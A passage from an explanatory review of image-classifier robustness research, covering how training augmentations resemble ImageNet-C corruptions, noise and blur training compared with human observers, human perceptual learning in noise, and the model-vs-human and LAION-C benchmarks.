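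where *a* runs through 100,000 random samples of the augmentation and *c* through 100 samples of the corruption. The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance.

The measure uses the minimum distance rather than the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption, because one close match among many unrelated training changes may be enough. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The networks' error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also found that adding noise to 10 to 20% of the training pictures was enough to raise accuracy on heavy salt-and-pepper noise from about 25% to about 91%.

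To test the distance, Mintun and colleagues formed all 512 subsets of nine simple image changes, five geometric and four to colour or shade. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each subset and compared the distances with the networks' errors on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of ImageNet-C. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a larger error. The prediction failed for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much from picture to picture.

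Some of the matches are easy to see. Blending shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, and subsets with sideways shifts were closer to motion blur. Networks trained on those subsets were also better at recognising motion-blurred pictures. Excluding the test corruptions from training is therefore not enough to make a test fair, because a different change can look much the same. But the 512 subsets are not independent evidence, since they all draw on the same nine changes.

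### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If the gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. They chose the ten most dissimilar from ImageNet-C before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, and set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 performed about as well on them as on the original benchmark.

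The table gives error rates, so lower is better. A gain is the reduction in error compared with ordinary training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
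| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AutoAugment is a set of image changes that an automatic search found to improve ordinary accuracy, and DeepAugment alters an image's representation inside another network. Every method's error was 0.7 to 7.3 points higher on the dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage, while AugMix, which uses a wider variety of changes, kept more than half.

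The dissimilar corruptions do not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust networks that don't rely mainly on data augmentation. Three had lower error on the dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C, one had almost the same error on both, and one had error about a percentage point higher on the dissimilar corruptions.

Most of the adversarial-noise-trained network's improvement in average error came from one of the ten corruptions, blue sample noise, where its error was 35.8%, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary network. On the other nine, the average error was 55.9% for the noise-trained network and 56.5% for the ordinary one. The noise-trained network did much better on two kinds of wave pattern but worse on several other corruptions, such as a checkerboard that covers parts of the picture. It came from Rusak and colleagues and had somewhat different training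 settings, so a difference of 0.6 points is too small to count as a benefit.

Blue sample noise is also a problem for the distance measure. Mintun and colleagues noted that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, yet their method placed it far from ImageNet-C. They suspected that the measure fails here, perhaps because one noise adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. The 2018 failure also involved two noises that look alike, uniform and salt-and-pepper. Mintun and colleagues did not measure the distance between those two, and if the method can give wrong distances for noises, even a large distance would not fully explain why the networks failed.

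Researchers still test on the dissimilar corruptions as well as the standard ones, for example in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025).

### Transfer in recent experiments

In Wiemann and colleagues' experiments, occasional epochs of Gaussian noise during fine-tuning also helped a vision transformer. Its error on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise was 64.3%, compared with 67.2% after fine-tuning without noise. When training also included AugMix, adding noise lowered the error by only one point, from 60.7% to 59.7%, so the two methods may partly provide the same benefit. The ResNet-50 results are harder to interpret because, without noise training, that network had an error of 89.1% on all of ImageNet-C, far above the 60.8% that Rusak and colleagues measured for their ResNet-50.

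Fine-tuning a transformer on one distortion does not always help with others. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. But accuracy hardly changed when copies trained on blur were tested on noise, or the reverse. Accuracy on clean pictures also stayed about the same, although the fine-tuning sets contained none.

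Weaker noise and less training may explain why Gao and colleagues found no transfer to blur, although Rusak and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used noise at levels 1, 2 and 4 of ImageNet-C, which have standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.26. In Rusak and colleagues' 2020 experiment, the mixture of weaker noises raised accuracy on defocus blur by 4 points, half the gain from noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Gao and colleagues also trained for at most ten epochs on 10,000 pictures, while Rusak and colleagues trained for 30 to 90 on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues had only 1,000 test pictures, so a gain of a point or two would have been hard to detect.

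In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) measured transfer among all 15 corruptions by adapting a separate copy of a pretrained network to each one. Their method computes a map of the picture regions that contribute to each category, then trains the network to produce the same map for a corrupted picture as the original network produces for the clean one. These steps alternate with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted pictures.

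Testing each copy on the 14 corruptions it had not adapted to gives 210 results. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, 138 of them stayed the same or improved. In the rest, the error, measured as a percentage of the older network AlexNet's error, rose by an average of only 0.84 points. On CIFAR-10-C, seven of the 210 got worse, six after adaptation to reduced contrast and one after adaptation to fog. Many of the others improved by more than 20 points.

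This is much more transfer than in 2018, but it may come largely from matching the maps. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned without that step, the error score for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C fell only from 186.0 to 166.0, even though the network had trained on that noise. The full method lowered it to 37.0. They did not publish a similar set of 210 results for fine-tuning alone.

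## Noise-trained and blur-trained networks compared with human observers

Training on noise or blur makes networks more like people in their accuracy and in which pictures they can recognise, though a large gap remains. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong published the main evidence in 2021 and 2024. In a 2025 study, they also had people practise on noisy pictures. People improved, but only on the kinds of object they had practised with.

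### Pixelated and cloudy noise

Jang and colleagues compared 20 people with eight pretrained networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet-152, on two kinds of noise. They used pixelated Gaussian noise, which is drawn independently for each pixel, and Fourier phase-scrambled noise, which looks like clouds. To make the cloudy noise, they averaged the Fourier amplitudes of all their test pictures, combined them with random phases and converted the result into an image. This noise has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a photograph, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The phase noise of 2018 was instead made by shifting the phases of the test picture itself.

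The researchers blended each picture with a separate noise pattern:

*T* = *wS* + (1 − *w*)*N*,

where *S* is the picture, *N* is the noise and *T* is the image on the screen. They called the weight *w* the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio, or SSNR. At 1 the picture is clean, and at 0 there is only noise. Lowering the SSNR therefore fades the picture as well as strengthening the noise. At 0.25, the picture keeps a quarter of its contrast and the noise has three times the picture's weight.

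Each person saw 800 greyscale pictures per session, for 200 milliseconds each, and chose among 16 categories such as bison, owl, jeep and teapot. The pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, so the networks had not trained on them, unlike in the Tübingen experiments. The threshold was the SSNR at which accuracy reached 50%, so a lower threshold means greater tolerance of noise.

| Observer | Pixelated Gaussian noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
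|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Pretrained networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The ratio of the noise's weight to the picture's weight gives a fairer idea of the gap. At the threshold for pixelated noise, this ratio was 2.9 for people and 0.87 for the networks, so people tolerated noise about 3.4 times as strong. That is close to the smallest human advantage in the 2017 study, 3.5 times. For phase-scrambled noise, the advantage was only about 1.8 times.

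Phase-scrambled noise was harder for people, while pixelated noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. The researchers had not matched the power of the two noises, and generating them differently could have made either one harder for everyone. But people and networks were tested on the same noise, so the mismatch can't explain why the networks did so much worse, relative to people, on pixelated noise.

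Jang and colleagues had not expected this, because pixelated noise is easy to reduce by averaging. Averaging four neighbouring pixels halves the noise and preserves most of the object. It reduces cloudy noise much less, because neighbouring pixels have similar errors. The pretrained networks evidently did little useful averaging.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance* reports face recognition thresholds of 0.17 for people and 0.25 for networks trained to identify faces. For objects, the thresholds were 0.26 for people and about 0.5 for networks. People therefore tolerated about 1.6 times as much noise as the networks on faces and nearly three times as much on objects.

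### What noise training changed

Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned VGG19 on 20,800 photographs from the 16 categories. Training at a single noise level improved accuracy on noisy pictures but lowered it on clean ones, as Geirhos and colleagues had also found. Mixing clean pictures into the training set solved this. Training worked best with noisy pictures at an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1 the task was too difficult, and the network learned less well.

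The final version of the network was trained on clean pictures and on both kinds of noise at SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. It tolerated more of each kind of noise than any of the 20 people did. Pixelated noise was now easier than phase-scrambled noise for the network, as it was for people.

This change of order suggests that pretrained networks fail to use information that people use, and that training can correct this. It doesn't show that the trained network uses the information in the same way as people. If pixelated noise leaves more usable information in a picture, any observer who uses most of that information will do better on it.

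Comparing individual pictures is a more demanding test. Another 20 people watched each of 800 objects emerge slowly from pixelated noise, with the SSNR rising by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds. They stopped the sequence when they were ready to name the object, and earned more money for correct answers at lower SSNRs. This gave an average human threshold for each picture, which the researchers compared with the network's.

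The noise-trained network's thresholds correlated with human thresholds at 0.53, compared with 0.24 for a control version of VGG19 that had received the same amount of extra training on clean pictures only. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in human thresholds that each network accounted for, about 28% and 6%. The average thresholds of two random halves of the 20 people correlated at 0.94. Two individuals would agree less, since averaging over ten people removes much of the random variation. But the network's thresholds were also compared with an average over people, so 0.94 is a reasonable guide to how well a better model could do.

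After naming each object, people painted over the parts of the picture that had helped them recognise it. The researchers found the pixels that contributed most to each network's output for the object's category by tracing that output back through the layers. Both networks' regions matched people's well when there was little noise, but only the noise-trained network's did in heavy noise.

Dodge and Karam inferred that a network's early layers most need to adapt to a distortion. In the noise-trained VGG19, however, the first layer hardly changed, and the network's responses became clearly more stable under noise only from about the fourth layer onward. The last two layers changed very little, which fits Dodge and Karam's finding that specialised networks could share their last three layers.

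Jang and colleagues also scanned the brains of eight people as they viewed 16 pictures, each shown clean, with pixelated noise and with phase-scrambled noise. They measured how similar the brain's responses were for every pair of these 48 images, and did the same for each layer of the networks. From the fourth layer onward, the noise-trained network's pattern of similarities matched the brain's better than the control network's did. Phase-scrambled noise disrupted the brain's responses to objects more than pixelated noise did, which was consistent with people's answers.

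### From artificial noise to salt-and-pepper noise and bad weather

Networks trained on only one of the two types of noise improved mainly on that type. But a network trained on Gaussian noise also did well on salt-and-pepper noise, unlike the 2018 network trained on uniform noise.

This result helps narrow down the causes of the 2018 failure. At an SSNR of 0.2, the photographs had 20% of their contrast, compared with 30% in 2018. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.13, equivalent to 0.67 at full contrast, which matches the 2018 uniform noise with a width of 0.35. Strong noise and faded photographs therefore don't prevent a network from generalizing between types of noise. The remaining differences include the architecture, the shape of the noise distribution, and starting from a pretrained network instead of random weights. A combination of these may have mattered.

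Training on phase-scrambled noise improved accuracy on high-pass filtered pictures but lowered it somewhat on blurred ones. When the network was trained on both types of noise, it kept the improvement without losing accuracy on blurred pictures.

To test networks on real scenes, the researchers trained VGG19 on noisy pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They collected 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog and 102 in clear conditions. The noise-trained and ordinary networks did equally well on the clear photographs, but the noise-trained one did better on those taken in bad weather. The difference was statistically significant for photographs that people had rated as moderately or strongly noisy. In Rusak and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, noise training barely helped with artificial snow and slightly lowered accuracy on artificial fog. Real photographs chosen for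 visible noise may contain more flakes and streaks, which look more like the training noise than an even haze does. The test included only eight kinds of vehicle, so it's unclear how far the gain extends to other objects.

### Training on blur

Blur is much more common in everyday vision than pixelated noise. Only the centre of the visual field has high resolution, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus look blurred. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) asked whether adding blur to the training pictures would make networks more like people.

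The researchers trained three versions of each of eight convolutional architectures from scratch on greyscale ImageNet pictures. One version trained only on clear pictures. For the "weak-blur" version, they estimated how blurred an object tends to be just before someone looks directly at it, using eye-tracking data from people who were walking, ordering coffee or making a sandwich. In the resulting mixture, 69.4% of pictures were clear, 21.3% had a blur of 1 pixel, and the rest had stronger blurs of up to 5 pixels. The "strong-blur" version trained equally often on clear pictures and on blurs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, to imitate the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze.

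Jang and Tong tested the networks on ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions and its four extra ones. Blur training improved performance by a statistically significant amount on 14 of the 19. The strong-blur networks did much better on all five kinds of blur and all four kinds of noise, and also improved on elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Jang and Tong's gain on noise is the most surprising result, because their networks had not trained on noise. On Caltech101, Dodge and Karam's blur-trained network had not improved on noise at all, and the 2018 blur-trained network from Geirhos and colleagues was close to chance on strong uniform noise. Jang and Tong trained on far more pictures than Dodge and Karam, and used milder test noise than Geirhos and colleagues. They also found that blur training made the networks respond more to low spatial frequencies, where pixelated noise is weak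 relative to a photograph.

Jang and Tong compared the networks with people on 17 tests for which Geirhos and colleagues had published human answers. Twelve used versions of the distortions from 2018, and the other five used sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures. The strong-blur networks were more accurate than the standard ones and more similar to people in which pictures they got right and wrong. Only one of the 17 tests used blur, so direct training on the tested distortion can't explain the overall gain.

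Blur training also improved the match with brain responses, mostly in the early visual areas. Part of this improvement came from the networks becoming worse at telling pictures apart. People's early visual areas responded similarly to different high-pass filtered objects. The standard networks separated these objects too well to match those responses, and the blur-trained networks separated them less. Resembling human vision is therefore a different goal from being robust, although blur training often helps with both.

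### Where blur training did not help

Strong-blur training did not help with reduced contrast, changes in colour saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. The contrast result is puzzling because blur training had clearly helped with low contrast in the 2018 experiment. The two experiments differ in the number of categories, the range of blurs and the way they reduced contrast, and neither study tested which of these differences matters.

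Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, reached a less favourable conclusion about blur training. They trained AlexNet on 16-class-ImageNet, blurring half the pictures in each batch by 4 pixels, and collected answers from 170 people online. The network became about as tolerant of blur as people, but it still did much worse than they did on pictures that contained only a narrow band of fine detail. It also failed on pictures with grey squares over every other tile, which had reduced people's accuracy only slightly in an earlier study.

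Yoshihara and colleagues also found a weaker effect on shape than Jang and Tong did. Both groups used pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a bottle with the texture of a clock. Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks chose shape over texture more than 60% of the time, though still less often than people did. In Yoshihara and colleagues' experiment, training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures increased the preference for shape only slightly. Their weaker blur may account for some of the difference, since Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks also showed only a small shift.

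Yoshihara and colleagues then tested whether tolerance of blur carries over between categories. They trained a network on sharp pictures from all 16 categories but blurred pictures from only eight. On blurred pictures, it scored 87% for those eight categories and 5% for the other eight, slightly below chance. When they withheld blurred pictures from just one category, the score for that category was 19%.

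These low scores probably understate what the network had learned about blurred objects. In the first version of the experiment, none of the blurred training pictures belonged to the other eight categories. A network could therefore raise its training accuracy by ruling out those categories whenever a picture was blurred, even if its earlier layers responded usefully to the object. Yoshihara and colleagues found that when only one category, trucks, lacked blurred examples, sharp and blurred copies of a picture produced similar responses within the network. When the network misclassified a truck, it usually answered "car".

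The order of training may matter as much as the amount of blur. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail, roughly as vision develops from birth to age 25. To control faint detail, they removed the weakest of the gratings that make up each picture and lowered the cut-off during training. The blur schedule alone helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but did almost nothing for noise or weather. The schedule for faint detail helped most. Together, the three schedules roughly doubled accuracy on severe noise, blur and weather effects compared with ordinary training.

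A difference in training may explain why Lu and colleagues' finding that blur alone did not help with noise seems to contradict Jang and Tong's result. Jang and Tong trained their networks on blurred pictures throughout, while Lu and colleagues gradually removed the blur. A network may lose its tolerance of blur once the pictures are sharp. Yoshihara and colleagues found that going from blurred to sharp pictures gave almost no lasting tolerance of blur for objects, and Jang (2021), in *Exploring the robust nature of human visual object recognition*, found that such a sequence helped with faces but not with objects.

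### Four hours of practice for people

Comparisons between trained networks and untrained people don't show how much people would improve with practice. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained 20 people on 800 noisy pictures in four sessions of about an hour each. Each picture was new and emerged slowly from pixelated Gaussian noise, as in the 2021 experiment. People named the object, marked the helpful parts of the picture, and then learned whether they were right.

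Over the four sessions, people answered at lower and lower SSNRs, while their accuracy stayed at about 90%. They might have just become more willing to answer early, so the researchers also measured each person's threshold, the SSNR at which they would be right 57% of the time, before and after training. These tests used new pictures shown for 200 milliseconds, and a program chose each picture's noise level based on the person's earlier answers. The thresholds also fell significantly.

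In a second experiment, 16 people practised only on animals and another 16 only on inanimate objects, with 400 pictures each. Everyone took the tests on both groups of categories. Dividing the average change in threshold by its standard deviation across people shows how large and consistent the improvement was. The published test statistics give these values:

| Practised on | Change on practised categories | Change on other categories |
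|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 (16 of 16 people improved) | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Inanimate objects | 1.1 (13 of 16 people improved) | 0.15 (not significant) |

People seem to have learned how certain kinds of object look in noise, well enough to recognise new examples. The second experiment rules out the possibility that people improved in the first only because they were used to the test or had learned to ignore pixelated noise in general, because either should have helped them with all the categories.

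The evidence that learning was specific is much stronger for animals than for inanimate objects. A significant change on one set of categories and a non-significant change on the other don't prove that the two changes differ. When Jang and Tong tested the difference directly, it was clear in the group that practised on animals (*p* = 0.0001) but not in the group that practised on inanimate objects (*p* = 0.099). They compared only these two broad categories, so nobody knows whether practice on bears and lions would help people recognise noisy owls.

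Guessing habits could also have contributed. Someone who has just practised on hundreds of noisy images of animals may be more likely to guess an animal when unsure, which would raise scores on animals. But it would also lower scores on inanimate objects, and those did not change significantly. Guessing could explain the result only if some general improvement had offset that loss.

### Networks trained on the same pictures

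Jang and Tong fine-tuned six pretrained convolutional networks on the same 800 pictures. Before this training, the networks tolerated far less noise than people. Afterwards, their thresholds were lower than people's before practice and did not differ significantly from people's after practice. So a network already trained on clean photographs doesn't need millions of noisy ones to match people on this task. The networks did need more repetition than people, who saw each training picture once. The networks went through the set 100 times, with new noise each time.

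The networks trained on only animals or only inanimate objects improved a great deal on the practised categories and moderately on the others. To avoid the problem of ruled-out categories, Jang and Tong counted only the outputs for the eight categories relevant to each test. People did not show this moderate gain on unpractised categories.

The researchers suspected that people had already made this general gain through everyday experience, so they first trained the networks with weak noise, at SSNRs from 0.6 to 1, on all 16 categories until the networks performed about as well as people did before practice. Further training with strong noise on half the categories then improved performance only on those categories, as it had in people.

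This is a good match, but it doesn't establish how people became robust. Jang and Tong chose a starting point to match people's, and a network that already tolerates noise has less room for general improvement. A visual system that was robust for another reason, such as its built-in structure, might also have shown only specific learning.

Experiments with VGG19 suggest that learning which carries over to new categories takes place in early layers, and category-specific learning in later ones. When only the first four layers could change, training on half the categories helped with all of them almost equally. When only layers 13 to 19 could change, it helped mainly with the trained categories. Jang and Tong inferred that practice had changed later stages of human vision, where responses depend more on whole objects than on simple features, but they did not scan participants' brains to check.

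### Noise training as a model of human robustness

These studies support noise training as a partial model of how adults recognise objects in noise. It gives networks a tolerance for noise and an order of difficulty similar to people's, and some agreement with people about individual pictures. With the right preliminary training, it also reproduces what people gain from practice. It is a less convincing model of how people cope with distortions in general, because its benefits are much narrower. In a 2025 study, networks trained on 400 pictures of either animals or inanimate objects in Gaussian noise also improved on other noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, but only slightly on blur and not on most other ImageNet-C corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found a larger benefit for blur, but they trained their networks on all of ImageNet.

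Blur training has broader effects than noise training, and its link to everyday vision makes it a more plausible part of human development. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Jang proposes that people become robust through frequent exposure to difficult viewing conditions, including blur. But strong-blur training did not help with fog, frost or snow, so blur can explain at most part of human robustness.

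The human results show that practice can improve recognition in noise, but not that people need practice on a distortion to cope with it, since participants were already far better than pretrained networks before their first session. Jang and Tong also trained and tested people on the same kind of noise, so their experiment did not measure whether practice on one distortion helps people with another. This could be tested by giving people a few hours of practice at recognising animals in Gaussian noise. If people learn from noise as the networks do, they should also get better at recognising animals in salt-and-pepper noise, but hardly any better at recognising blurred ones.

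## Networks trained on much more data, and distortions new to them

By 2021, the best networks could name distorted objects about as accurately as people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks on 17 kinds of altered picture, and the best ones beat people on twelve. Many of these networks had trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and a training set gathered from the web may include some of the test distortions. In 2025, Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with LAION-C, a set of six distortions meant to be rare on the web. On each distortion, at least one network was more accurate than the average person.

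### New human answers for 17 tests

Twelve of the 17 tests reuse pictures from the 2018 study. Each participant in that study saw different pictures, so nobody could check whether people and networks failed on the same ones. The researchers therefore showed the same pictures to four new people per distortion and cropped every picture to the 224 by 224 pixels that the networks process.

The other five tests change a picture's style. Sketches are black-and-white drawings, edge pictures contain only outlines, and silhouettes show only a filled-in shape. Stylised pictures keep the layout of a photograph but have the texture of a painting. Conflict pictures combine one object's shape with another's texture. Each of these tests had five to ten participants. The totals across all 17 tests are 90 participants and 85,120 trials.

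The procedure for people was otherwise much the same as in 2018. For the networks, the researchers averaged the softmax values in each group instead of adding them up, so large groups no longer had an advantage.

They published the pictures, the human answers and the testing program as a benchmark called model-vs-human. Its overall accuracy score weights all 17 tests equally and leaves out undistorted pictures and any distortion strength at which people averaged less than 20%. Leaving out the strongest distortions may slightly favour people, because a network can sometimes recognise pictures that people can only guess at, as VGG16 did at 1% contrast in 2017.

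### Where networks overtook people

The best networks were more accurate than people on greyscale, false colour, low contrast, high-pass filtering, phase noise, power equalisation, rotation, uniform noise, all three eidolon series and stylised pictures. People were still more robust on low-pass filtering (blur), sketches, edge pictures, silhouettes and conflict pictures. In 2018, people had a large lead on seven distortions, but they kept it only on blur.

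All five tests on which people beat networks remove an object's fine texture or make it misleading. But networks did better than people on stylised pictures, which also have misleading texture. The conflict test is unusual because its pictures have no clearly right answer. The benchmark counts the shape as correct, so the score depends on which cue an observer prefers as well as on how much the observer can recognise.

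These results compare the best of 52 networks with the average of a few people, which favours the networks. Averaged over all 17 tests, only two networks did better than people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 72% for people.

### The effect of more training pictures

Training on more pictures raised accuracy more than anything else the researchers examined. The table gives average scores on the 17 tests for some of the networks.

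| Network | Training pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M training | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, SWSL training | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 1.2 million | 70.6% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

BiT-M and SWSL are methods for training ordinary convolutional networks on larger collections of images. ViT-L is a large vision transformer. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, and Noisy Student is a convolutional network trained partly on labels from another network.

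The researchers fitted a regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to accuracy. Training on a dataset larger than ImageNet had a very strong effect (*p* = 5 × 10⁻⁹). Being a transformer had no significant effect of its own, but the benefit of extra data differed between transformers and convolutional networks.

The regression only distinguishes between ImageNet and anything larger, so it can't show how accuracy grows with the number of pictures. The three versions of ResNet-50 give a rough idea. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points between 1.2 million and 14 million pictures, but by only 2.3 more between 14 million and 940 million. The training methods and labels also differed, so the number of pictures may not fully account for these gains.

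More training data did not always make a network robust. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on nearly every test except high-pass filtering. Better labels don't seem to explain why the transformer version did well, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images relabeled by CLIP was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The 52 networks included eight that had learned without labels. Such self-supervised networks often learn to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Five were no more robust than ordinary networks, but the three that used a method called SimCLR did much better than those five on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. Networks trained on labelled pictures with the same random alterations did just as well as the SimCLR networks, so the gains came from the alterations and not from learning without labels.

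SimCLR's alterations are cropping, resizing, flipping, colour distortion and Gaussian blur. None of them is noise, so the improvement on uniform noise is cross-distortion generalization. This result fits Jang and Tong's finding that blur training also helps with noise. The improvement on low contrast is less surprising, because colour distortion usually includes changes in contrast.

### Adversarial training and random distortions

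Adversarial training, which uses small changes calculated for each picture to make the network fail, made networks worse at handling random distortions. Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise was different because their generator produced random noise independently of the picture.

Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50, each with a different limit on the size of the calculated changes. This size is measured in the same way as the size of Rusak and colleagues' noise.

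| Largest change allowed in training | Average accuracy on the 17 tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 55.1% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 3 | 53.0% |
| 5 | 50.1% |

The averages probably understate how much adversarial training harmed performance on random distortions, because they include the conflict pictures. Adversarial training made networks more likely to choose an object's shape over its texture, which counts as correct on those pictures.

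Rotating the picture by 90 degrees had the most striking effect, cutting the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 50%. Ordinary networks had also done badly on rotated pictures in 2018, so adversarial training may not be responsible for the whole loss.

The changes used in adversarial training are tiny compared with the distortions in these tests. A change of size 5 typically alters each value by about 0.013, compared with about 0.10 for the Gaussian noise at which Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified half the pictures. This difference could explain why training on such small, carefully chosen changes failed to help with large random ones, but not why it made performance worse. The researchers suggest a possible trade-off between ignoring irrelevant changes and staying sensitive to relevant ones, but they did not test this.

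### When the web already contains the distortion

A network trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures may score well on a distortion partly because it saw similar distortions in training. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. They also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that test sets based on a picture's style overlap with LAION-400M.

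Geirhos and colleagues had raised the same concern about CLIP, whose training set is private. They thought CLIP had probably trained on many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but not on many eidolons or conflict pictures. The best networks also beat people on eidolons, so exposure to the test distortions is unlikely to explain all the progress by 2021.

The effect of exposure is hard to measure. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy at the middle strength of ImageNet-C for OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on web pictures, and for a baseline network pretrained on ImageNet. OpenCLIP did much better on defocus blur (65.5% vs. 49.5%) and fog (69.0% vs. 59.8%). It had a small lead on JPEG compression (72.8% vs. 68.6%) and none on pixelation (69.7% vs. 70.1%).

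Comparing OpenCLIP with the baseline network can't settle how much exposure to distortions in training matters. If exposure were the main reason for OpenCLIP's robustness, we would expect larger gains on compression and pixelation, which are very common on the web. But ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, so compression was not new to the baseline network, and the two networks differ in other ways.

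### Six artificial distortions

To make exposure less likely, Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 photographs, producing 131,040 test pictures. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, whereas those in model-vs-human come from its training set. The 16 categories in the new test partly differ from those of 2018 and include butterflies, fruit, musical instruments and snakes.

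| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the red, green and blue layers | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the picture's width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture with short, bent line segments in the average local colour | 224 columns | 60 columns |
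| Geometric shapes | Adds overlapping squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Adds 16-pixel squares cut from other photographs | 100 squares | 1,200 squares |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes the squares of a 14 by 14 grid alternately lighter and darker | Brightness changes of 50 | Changes of 150 to 255 |

Geometric shapes cover between 62% and 93% of the object, depending on the strength, and stickers cover between 66% and 92%.

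To check that the new pictures differ from web pictures, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of features that a network extracts from two collections of pictures. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore less like a typical collection of web pictures than ImageNet-C is, but a distance between whole collections can't prove that a particular distortion is absent from the web. For example, photographic mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures are established art styles, so the web must contain some of both.

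The researchers began with a larger pool of distortions, found that networks could handle the simpler ones, and chose those that were challenging enough. This selection made the test harder for networks, so a high network score is more convincing.

### People and networks on LAION-C

The researchers tested 19 people in a laboratory, each on 600 pictures. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 experiments, so they could move their eyes to look at several parts of it. They then had two seconds to choose a category. The warm-up used different distortions from the main test, so participants did not practise on the six new ones.

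The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The "best network" is whichever of the study's main networks scored highest on that distortion. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
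| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |

Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so about six people took each test, and the "best person" is not the same person for every distortion. With about 300 pictures per person and distortion, an individual's score has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, so the narrow gaps between the best person and the best network on mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures are uncertain. At the strongest setting of vertical lines, people still outperformed every network.

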